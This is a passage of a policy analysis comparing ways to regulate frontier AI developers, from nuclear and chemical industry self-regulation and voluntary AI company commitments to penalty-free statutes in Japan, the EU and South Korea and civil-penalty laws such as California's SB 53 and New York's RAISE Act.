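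The institute also had a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Peer criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania worked much better after the commission had closed the plant. The institute had criticised the plant for years without much effect on its owner, Philadelphia Electric. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following January the institute's president wrote to Philadelphia Electric's directors and blamed its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

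Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one a year by the late 1990s. The commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to the institute. Both missed a problem that had been growing for years at the Davis-Besse plant, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

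The institute also relied on secrecy to keep plant operators candid with each other. It gave the commission its reports on safety events on condition that they stayed confidential. A campaign group sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the commission withhold them, partly so that companies would keep volunteering such information. This meant that people living near a plant could not read the reports about it.

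AI companies face some of the same risk from one another's failures, since a disaster involving one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them. But most American electricity companies in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could help a neighbour without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they may benefit from a rival's embarrassment.

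### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had a similar motive to regulate itself but much weaker means of enforcement. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A few years later the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. In the early years the programme did not require outside certification, and the association does not appear to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

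In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme reduced its members' pollution. They followed about 3,600 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996, using the data on toxic releases that plants had to report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join, and members improved no faster than non-members after the programme began. Some evidence suggested that members improved more slowly.

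Companies chose whether to join, so members' pollution might have followed a different trend even without the programme. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used statistical methods designed to deal with this problem on a sample of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

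The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by about 69%. One plausible reason is that an explosion costs the company money and embarrasses the rest of the industry, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. If AI is similar, voluntary rules should do more to stop a company's AI agents from damaging its own systems than to limit slow or scattered harm to people outside the company.

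### What AI companies did with their promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks, to reward outsiders who found flaws, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The White House did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

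Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments, which did not specify exactly what a company had to do to "advance privacy", for example.

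The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest with 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero. The average for rewarding outsiders who reported flaws was 34%.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would still score zero. The 92% average for labelling AI-generated audio and images is inflated, because half the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically. The study also had no scores from before July 2023, so it couldn't show how much difference the promises made. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, against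 41% for the rest. Peer pressure might explain the gap, or the members, which include the biggest developers, might have had more safety staff to begin with.

The next set of promises, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies signed at first, and four joined later. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report on the summit after Seoul, they committed to developing safety frameworks. These were supposed to define an intolerable level of risk and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

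OpenAI reported that since Seoul it had published safety reports for five models, set up a network of outside testers, and made agreements under which the American and British AI safety institutes had tested two of its models. The promises left much open to dispute, as in Google's case. In March 2025 Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public, calling it experimental, and published the first safety information about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

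Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Most of the companies had therefore kept the easily checked part of their promise by publishing a framework, but the frameworks were weak by the standards of older industries.

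### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is the most prominent attempt so far at self-regulation by American AI companies. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it with President Trump. It fits on one page and describes four layers of control, which IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* sets out:

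- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

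The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls this in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard, but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States compares the Accord with the agreements his old office negotiated, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the companies say they "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place, which isn't a promise they could break. That reading is slightly too harsh,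 because the companies also wrote that they "are committed to doing this". But the text lacks the detail an outsider would need to check whether they have done it. It doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could satisfy it with an undemanding auditor.

The original text had no deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December 2026. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

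The Accord provides for no consequ
ence if a company misses these dates or fails its audit, though the other five companies could complain. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that openly abandoned the Accord would be much safer legally than one that pretended to comply, for example by lying about having an auditor. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* recounts that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces that law, was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their disclosures and their containment of AI agents.

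AI Central, a commentator's newsletter, objects instead that the Accord asks for nothing new. It argues that every signatory already had all four layers, so if Congress later made them compulsory, the signatories would have written rules they already met, while smaller developers would have to pay for all four. The December deadlines cast some doubt on the claim that the signatories already had everything, since a company with a suitable auditor would not need until the end of the month to hire one. The burden on smaller developers is a real problem with letting leading companies write the rules. The nuclear industry mostly avoided this problem because nearly every operator belonged to the institute and new competitors were rare.

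### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six weeks after the Accord, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands, Bahrain and ten companies signed it (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both documents. Google and Meta signed only the Accord. Microsoft signed only the Paris Call, though its chief executive had attended the White House event. Neither the United States nor China signed in Paris.

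The Paris Call is broader than the Accord. Developers promised to inform the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build in ways of shutting them down, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The signatories also agreed to improve early warnings of serious incidents. Governments agreed, among other things, to create confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm.

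The biggest practical difference between the Accord and the Paris agreement is who sees the results. Under the Accord, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The Paris signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Outsiders could then compare companies without searching through blog posts, as Wang and colleagues had to do. But the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), so a company could delay publishing for years without missing a deadline.

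Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*). But he thought it would fail without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before. The nuclear case partly supports him, since the institute was backed by a regulator from the start.

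### Private regulators with a state licence

Ball proposes a way to keep the speed and expertise of private rule-making while giving companies a stronger reason to take part. A government would license several private bodies to set safety standards for frontier developers and certify those that met them. Joining would be voluntary. In return, a certified developer would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits for damages, when a customer misused its model to harm someone. If a criminal used a certified company's model to break into a hospital's computers, for example, the hospital could not win damages from the company for failing to prevent the misuse. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law.

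Ball wants more than one private body because nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety works best. One body might rely on yearly audits and another on continuous monitoring, and they could also compete on cost. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the economist Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a stricter version. Governments would require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators, and would set the outcomes those regulators had to achieve.

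Developers might choose whichever body asks the least of them. Something like this has happened with car emissions tests in New York, where private garages decide whether a vehicle passes. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Victor Bennett and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Each garage had thousands of potential customers. A body that certified frontier developers might have only three or four, so losing one would do it much more harm.

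Ball's proposal includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. The government would audit the private bodies and could revoke the licence of one that ignored violations. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose its protection from lawsuits. These safeguards need officials who can tell a lenient certifier from an efficient one, which takes some of the technical expertise that the government supposedly lacks. Their job would still be easier than a conventional regulator's, because they could compare several bodies' work and re-test a few models.

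The reward may also be too small, or leave victims worse off. If courts would rarely hold a developer liable for its customers' misuse anyway, protection from such claims is worth little, and few companies will accept demanding standards to get it. The protection is valuable if courts would often hold developers liable, but then victims lose claims they would have won, and they are better off only if certification prevents enough harm to make up for that. A legislature could reduce their losses by requiring certified developers to pay into a compensation fund, as nuclear operators must after a large accident. That would also give each developer a financial reason to object when a rival's certifier was too lenient.

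## The case for statutes without penalties

Ball's private regulators could set standards only for companies that chose to join. A legislature can instead impose a duty on every company without attaching a penalty. The Human Tissue Act 1961 is weak evidence against this approach because, besides having no penalties, it had a vague duty and no regulator, and hardly any doctors had read it. A modern statute could correct those other faults without adding penalties. Japan passed an AI statute without penalties in 2025. The European Union and South Korea planned fines from the start, but delayed them until the duties had applied for a while.

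### Why leave out the punishment

A penalty needs a definite duty, because it is unfair to fine a company for breaking a rule that nobody could have understood. Legislators who don't yet know which safety tests work will struggle to define such a duty. They can instead write a broad duty without a penalty and let officials fill in the details through guidelines that they update as the technology changes. The Japanese government calls its version of this "agile governance", according to *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The theory is that rigid rules written in advance soon become obsolete in a field like AI, and may hold back useful work in the meantime.

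Leaving out penalties may also win the industry's cooperation. Supporters of self-regulation expect companies to be more candid with each other than with the state, but companies might be nearly as candid with officials who can only give advice.

Governments also worry about companies going elsewhere. FPF describes the Japanese Act as a response to low investment. One index ranked Japan twelfth in the world for private spending on AI, and the government wanted to make Japan the most "AI-friendly" country. This argument is weaker for frontier developers. The European and South Korean laws apply to foreign companies with customers there, so a developer gains little by moving its headquarters. If it withdrew its product instead, it would lose those customers.

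Finally, a duty without its own penalty can still matter under other laws. For example, a court hearing a negligence claim might treat the duty as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

### Changing behaviour by stating what is expected

Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law, a phrase that Cass Sunstein popularised in a 1996 article. Richard McAdams, in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), explains two ways it could work without any threat of punishment. A new law gives people information, for instance that legislators have looked at an activity and think it dangerous. It also helps people predict what others will do.

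Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to delay a release for safety tests. If both delay, each earns $10 million. If both rush, each earns $6 million. If only one delays, it earns $2 million and its rival earns $8 million. Each developer does best by copying the other, so its choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Let q be the probability that the rival will delay. Delaying is the better choice when

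10q + 2(1 − q) > 8q + 6(1 − q)

which means that q must be more than two-thirds. A developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to delay or rush will therefore rush. If Parliament then makes testing a legal duty, and the developer raises its estimate to three-quarters, it will delay, even though nobody can punish it for rushing.

The result depends on the payoffs. If a developer that rushed alone earned $12 million instead of $8 million, rushing would earn more whatever its rival did, and a statement of what is expected would not sway a company that cared only about money. Competition between frontier developers may often be like this, because the first to release a much better model can win many customers.

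Some evidence suggests that a legal duty can change behavior even without a substantial penalty. Several Swiss cantons used to require people to vote, with only a symbolic fine for those who didn't. Patricia Funk's *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007) found that turnout fell significantly when cantons abolished the duty. In a laboratory experiment published in 2008, Roberto Galbiati and Pietro Vertova asked people to contribute to a shared fund. Stating a minimum contribution raised the average contribution even when the financial incentives stayed the same, but contributions still declined as the game went on. Both studies were about individuals. A company's staff may feel similarly bound by a law, but they also have to persuade managers who are looking at the cost.

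### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and the Act came fully into force on 1 September. Most of it concerns the government. It created an AI Strategy Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister, to draw up a national AI plan. Only Article 7 of the 28 articles is really addressed to companies, according to *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm One Asia Lawyers.

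Article 7 covers any business that develops or offers AI, or uses it in its work, so a shop with a chatbot probably counts. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a guide for lawyers, the article requires these businesses to cooperate with national and local government measures. According to FPF, it requires only a reasonable effort to cooperate. The article also encourages businesses to use more AI, which is unusual alongside a safety duty.

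The government's powers are mostly in Article 16. It can collect information about how people develop and use AI, and analyse cases where improper use has infringed someone's rights. It can then give guidance and advice to the businesses involved. According to Chambers, the government may also publish relevant information. Japanese news outlets expected this to include naming companies after serious infringements, and FPF thought naming could be a powerful deterrent in a business culture that values reputation highly.

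Guidelines supply most of the detail. The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted one set under the Act in December 2025, and the government updated its separate guidelines for AI businesses in March 2026. One Asia Lawyers warns companies that the lack of penalties does not mean they can ignore the Act or the guidelines.

### What happened when officials used it

In January 2026 the government said it would use the Act to examine sexual deepfakes, which are fake obscene images of real people. The chief cabinet secretary promised to analyse incidents and international trends, according to The Japan News' *Government to Investigate Sexual Deepfake Issue* (2026). This was a fairly natural use of Article 16, since the images had already infringed the rights of the people in them.

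In August the government adopted a code on training data, based on the Act, that covers both Japanese and foreign companies. A company that accepts the code describes on its website what kinds of data it used and how it collected them. A company that rejects it is supposed to explain why. The Jiji Press headline *Japan to Require AI Firms to Disclose Training Data* is misleading because the code is not binding, and a company that neither complies nor explains breaks no enforceable rule.

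By then ministers were reconsidering the Act. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* reports that they had revised the national AI plan in July, partly because new models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could be used for cyberattacks. In October a government working group of seven experts began to review the law. At its first meeting, members thought voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in some places and not in others, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One problem they raised was that the article assumes an infringement has already happened, so it was unclear whether officials could demand a report about a danger that had not yet hurt anybody.

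The working group's outline of 18 November gave firmer evidence that some companies had not cooperated with government investigations under Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) points out that the outline did not name the companies or the investigations. Publicity was supposed to take the place of a fine in cases like this. Officials may have had good reasons for discretion, such as wanting the companies' help later, but a company that expects discretion has little reason to fear publicity.

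On 27 November a Japanese government panel set out a plan to add duties and penalties for powerful AI services that could cause widespread harm. Providers would have to block help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to report serious harm. If a provider skipped a safety measure, the government would first recommend a correction, then issue an order if the provider ignored the recommendation without a valid reason. Only a provider that disobeyed the order, or refused a request for a report, would face punishment. The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen, or about $627,000, but the official outline gives no figure, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026). Ministers are expected to send a bill to parliament in 2027.

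Companies disagreed about the voluntary system. Anthropic's Japanese branch told the working group that developers' voluntary efforts were not enough, and supported binding rules for the most advanced models. Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before release. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, worried that if the rules did not cover foreign providers, the burden would fall on companies that took precautions in Japan.

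Japan's experience supports part of the case for starting without penalties. The Act required the government to review it, and officials learned within about fifteen months where voluntary cooperation failed. Britain, by contrast, took more than forty years to replace the 1961 Act. But Japan's experience weakens the claim that leaving out penalties wins cooperation, because some companies refused to cooperate even though this was the one thing clearly asked of them under the Act.

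### Duties before fines in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has large fines, but they took effect later than the duties. From 2 August 2025, companies that released new general-purpose models in the EU had to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models also had to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could not fine them for breaking these duties until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply.

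The best public evidence from that year is the list of companies that signed a code of practice, which they could use to help show that they were complying. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Most of the leading Western developers were therefore willing to commit themselves a year before anyone could fine them. But signing a code is easier than following it, and there seems to be no published count of how many companies met the duties that year.

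Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because the companies knew that fines were coming. Suppose a compliance system costs $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. A company that will need the system next August saves only about $1 million by waiting a year. If the law never carried penalties, it could save the $3 million as well. High compliance during a grace period is therefore weak evidence that companies would obey a law that never carries penalties.

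The Commission could also use other laws. In January 2026, it opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, which already provided for fines, after the chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people on the social network X.

### South Korea's grace period

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and those that supply AI for sensitive uses such as healthcare must manage its risks and keep humans in charge. The science ministry can order a company to correct a breach, but it promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so fines could begin in January 2027 at the earliest.

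The fines are small in any case, with a maximum of 30 million won (about $21,000 by FPF's conversion). Even if the ministry caught every violator, a company could pay less in fines than it would spend on testing. Even after the grace period ends, the law will probably depend mainly on corrective orders, publicity and companies' wish to be seen obeying it.

The ministry started work on amendments two months after the Act took effect. ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'* (2026) describes several problems the ministry found. The Act's special safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, but the ministry had acknowledged that no South Korean company reached that level. The Act's labelling rule for deepfakes was so broad that it could cover an invented landscape. It is better to find such mistakes before fining anyone under the Act. However,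 one industry insider complained that revising the law so early made it look unstable. Companies may put off compliance if they expect the duties to change.

There seem to be no published compliance rates for South Korea yet. A better-measured example comes from a British law on a different subject.

### The Modern Slavery Act

Section 54 of Britain's Modern Slavery Act 2015 applies to companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million. Every year, each must publish a statement of the steps it has taken to keep slavery out of its business and supply chains, or state that it has taken none. The board must approve the statement and a director must sign it.

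Section 54 sets no fine for failing to publish a statement. The government can ask the High Court for an injunction ordering a company to comply, and a company that disobeyed would be in contempt of court and could face an unlimited fine. No minister is known to have sought such an injunction. A company that ignores section 54 therefore faces almost no legal risk, and if the government did act, the company could still avoid punishment by publishing the statement late.

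An independent review that the government commissioned estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all. It recommended warnings, then fines and eventually disqualifying directors. The biggest companies did better. In 2022 researchers from Lancaster University, working with Britain's accounting regulator and its anti-slavery commissioner, examined 100 large listed companies and found that about one in ten had no statement and that many of the existing statements were vague.

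About 60% compliance is low for a legal duty, but the simple formula for deterrence predicts none if a statement costs anything and the expected penalty is close to zero. A statement of a few pages costs little to write, and investors and large customers often ask to see it. Frontier developers are few and famous, so they are more like the listed companies than an obscure wholesaler. However, a proper safety test costs far more than a statement and delays a product.

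Companies can also publish reports without preventing slavery. Australia passed a similar reporting law in 2018, also without penalties, and an official review in 2023 found no hard evidence that it had yet caused meaningful change for people living in slavery.

Active supervision seems to help a lot. Since 2017 British employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay. Well over a thousand missed the first deadline. The equality regulator wrote to them and threatened investigations, and within months it announced that every employer it believed the rule covered had reported. It could pursue the latecomers because it knew who they were, whereas the Home Office, which is responsible for section 54, had no reliable list of the companies that had to publish a statement.

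### How other laws can give a penalty-free duty force

A statute could require developers to test each model for hacking ability before release and publish the results, but set no penalty. If a developer skipped the test and criminals used its model to shut down a hospital's computers, several other laws might still make the developer pay.

To win a negligence claim, the hospital would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable company would, and so caused the damage. The statute helps most with the second of these, because it is hard to argue that a reasonable company would skip a test the legislature requires. Many American courts go further and treat breaking a safety statute as negligence in itself, if the statute was meant to protect people like the victim from that kind of harm. English courts allow a direct claim for breach of a statute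 only if Parliament intended one, but they can still use the statute as evidence of what a careful company does.

The claim often fails on causation. Suppose skipping the test raises the chance of such an attack from 10% to 15%. Of every 15 attacks, ten would have happened anyway, so the probability that skipping the test caused any particular attack is one third. A civil court normally requires a probability of more than half. Each hospital could therefore lose its case, even though the developer's choice caused a third of the attacks.

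A duty to cooperate with the government, like Japan's, would help the hospital even less, because it doesn't describe how to build a safe model. Official guidelines are more useful, but they can also protect the company. Japan's communications ministry planned to make it easier for businesses that follow its AI security guidelines to get legal protection, according to マイナビニュース's *【総務省】AIの安全性確保へ指針案 事業者に情報漏えい対策要請* (2026). A separate Japanese panel expects to discuss until about June 2027 how to divide liability between AI developers and users, according to Tin Tức's *Nhật Bản xây dựng nguyên tắc cải cách AI*. Companies there therefore cannot yet be sure what a breach would cost them.

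**Misrepresentation.** A duty to publish forces a company to make statements, and other laws punish false ones. If the developer falsely claimed to have run the test, customers who relied on the claim could sue, and investors might too. Published statements can also support a negligence case. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers sue a British mining company over pollution from its subsidiary's copper mine, partly because the company had published material claiming responsibility for environmental standards across the group.

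This gives a company a reason to publish as little as it can. "We take security seriously" is too vague to be false, and a company that publishes nothing has made no claim for anyone to rely on. A disclosure law can also block a lawsuit. California has its own supply-chain reporting law, and in *Barber v. Nestlé* (2015) customers argued that the company should have disclosed more about forced labour in the supply chain for its cat food. A federal judge dismissed the case because the legislature had already decided what companies must disclose.

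**Unfair-competition law.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any "unlawful" business practice, so breaking another statute can support a claim even if that statute has no penalty. Public prosecutors can seek civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private claimants must have lost money or property, and they can win an injunction or their money back but not damages. The hospital might get nothing if it never paid the developer. No one can bring such a claim if the legislature made another remedy exclusive.

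In Germany, competitors can sue a company that gains an advantage by breaking rules on market conduct. Rival AI developers would understand the evidence better than most prosecutors. But a rival that had skipped the same required safety test would be unlikely to sue, and a German court might decide that a duty to send reports to a ministry is not a rule on market conduct.

A government can refuse to buy from companies that ignore their duties. British public bodies, for instance, have asked bidders for large contracts whether they comply with section 54. If a developer expects to earn $50 million from public contracts and thinks skipping a test would create a one-in-five chance of losing them, its expected loss is $10 million, which may be more than the test costs. The threat is weak against a company that sells mainly to private customers, or if officials depend on the company's model and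 have no good substitute.

**Licence conditions.** A regulator that licenses an activity can make obeying a penalty-free duty a condition of the licence. The Human Tissue Authority does something similar when it considers breaches of its codes in licensing decisions. Most countries do not license frontier developers, so the condition would have to fall on licensed customers, such as banks. A financial regulator could forbid banks from using models whose test results have not been published. That would put pressure on a developer with many banking customers, but it would not affect models the developer used only internally.

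## The case for civil penalties

If a statute imposes a duty but no penalty, a company that breaches it can be made to pay only under some other law, and victims who sue may be unable to prove that the breach caused their losses. A state suing for a civil penalty only has to prove the breach itself, such as a skipped safety test, and it can sue before anyone has suffered harm.

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have chosen civil penalties for frontier developers. Supporters argue that these penalties can deter a company about as well as a criminal fine, without the difficulties of a criminal trial.

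### What the state has to prove

Under California's SB 53, the state can seek a civil penalty without showing that anybody intended the breach or knew about it. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows penalties when a large frontier developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own safety framework. State of mind matters mainly for the statements, since lawmakers exempted statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

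Suppose one team at a developer postpones a safety test, a second team assumes the first has run it, and a third releases the model. Perhaps nobody knew enough to be guilty of a crime, and a prosecutor would struggle to find a senior manager whose state of mind could count as the company's. California could still seek a penalty, because the company has broken its framework. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model only for an intentional or negligent breach, but negligence is much easier to prove than knowledge.

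The lower standard of proof also makes civil penalties easier to impose. A judge who thought it 75% likely that the developer had skipped the test would have to find against it in a civil case but acquit it in a criminal one. If judges imposed penalties in many cases like that, about a quarter of the companies penalized would be innocent. Most legal systems tolerate more of these mistakes when a defendant can lose only money.

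Civil enforcement can also be quicker, especially when a regulator can impose the penalty itself, but large cases are often still slow. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's shopping service in 2010 and fined the company €2.4 billion in 2017, and Google lost its final appeal only in 2024. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury trial. A future federal AI regulator might therefore have to go to court to impose its larger penalties.

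A court can act much sooner if the state asks for an injunction, which is an order to do something or to stop doing it. Judges can issue a temporary injunction before the trial. In California, if a statute authorises injunctions and a public body shows that it will probably win, the judge starts by presuming that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. Temporary injunctions may be the biggest advantage of civil law when a dangerous test is still running, because a fine after the trial would come too late. SB 53's penalty section doesn't mention injunctions, so California has to get them through other laws.

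### The laws compared

| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Attorney General, alongside a new oversight office | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |
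| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours; hire an outside auditor every year | Attorney General; a state agency for missing registrations | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for failing to register | 1 January 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Document the model; for the most powerful models, also reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

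All three state laws put their heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model above a threshold of computing power. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish a report on each new model and to report serious incidents (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). But its penalty section covers only the large developers, so a smaller developer that breaches those duties faces no penalty under SB 53.

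New York has put more effort into detecting breaches. Its new office, DIGIT, is part of the state's financial regulator, and fees from developers fund it (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*). A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). A year earlier, California's Attorney General had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Jenner & Block, *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps*, 2025). If the certainty of a penalty deters companies more than its severity, these staff may matter more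 than the size of the fines.

The maximum fines in both state laws were originally ten times as large. SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million before it was amended, according to the Assembly's analysis. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, along with injunctions, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

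Some New York lawmakers now want fines well above the original figures. Their bill, RAISE Act 2.0, would fine a developer up to $1 million per day for a first violation and $3 million per day for a later one, according to the news site PYMNTS. A repeat violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $90 million. The bill would also require annual outside audits and quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. It would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, including one that trains very powerful models before it has much to sell.

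The same bill would require a senior officer to certify the company's filings. That would give the officer a personal reason to ask whether they are true and make it harder for the company to blame a false filing on a misunderstanding among junior staff.

### Fines compared with revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Fortune reported that November in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $128,000 a minute. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of that revenue, and the $90 million fine for a 30-day repeat violation under RAISE 2.0 equals roughly half a day. The $1,000 that Illinois will be able to charge for each day without a registration equals less than half a second.

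Revenue is an imperfect measure of a fine's effect, because a company can have huge revenue and no profit. These comparisons make the fines look absurd, but Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so a $90 million fine would have increased that loss by about 16%.

Whether a fine deters a company depends on how much the company would gain by breaking the rule. Suppose investigating and reporting an incident costs $50,000 in staff time, and a company that stays silent has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $1 million fine. The expected penalty is $100,000, so the company does better by reporting, however large its revenue is. But suppose the company's own framework requires another week of testing before it releases a model that would earn $10 million a week in profit. Even if the company were certain to pay the $1 million, it would gain $9 million by releasing the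 model a week early. Current state fines are probably large enough to make companies publish documents and file reports, but far too small to make them delay a valuable release.

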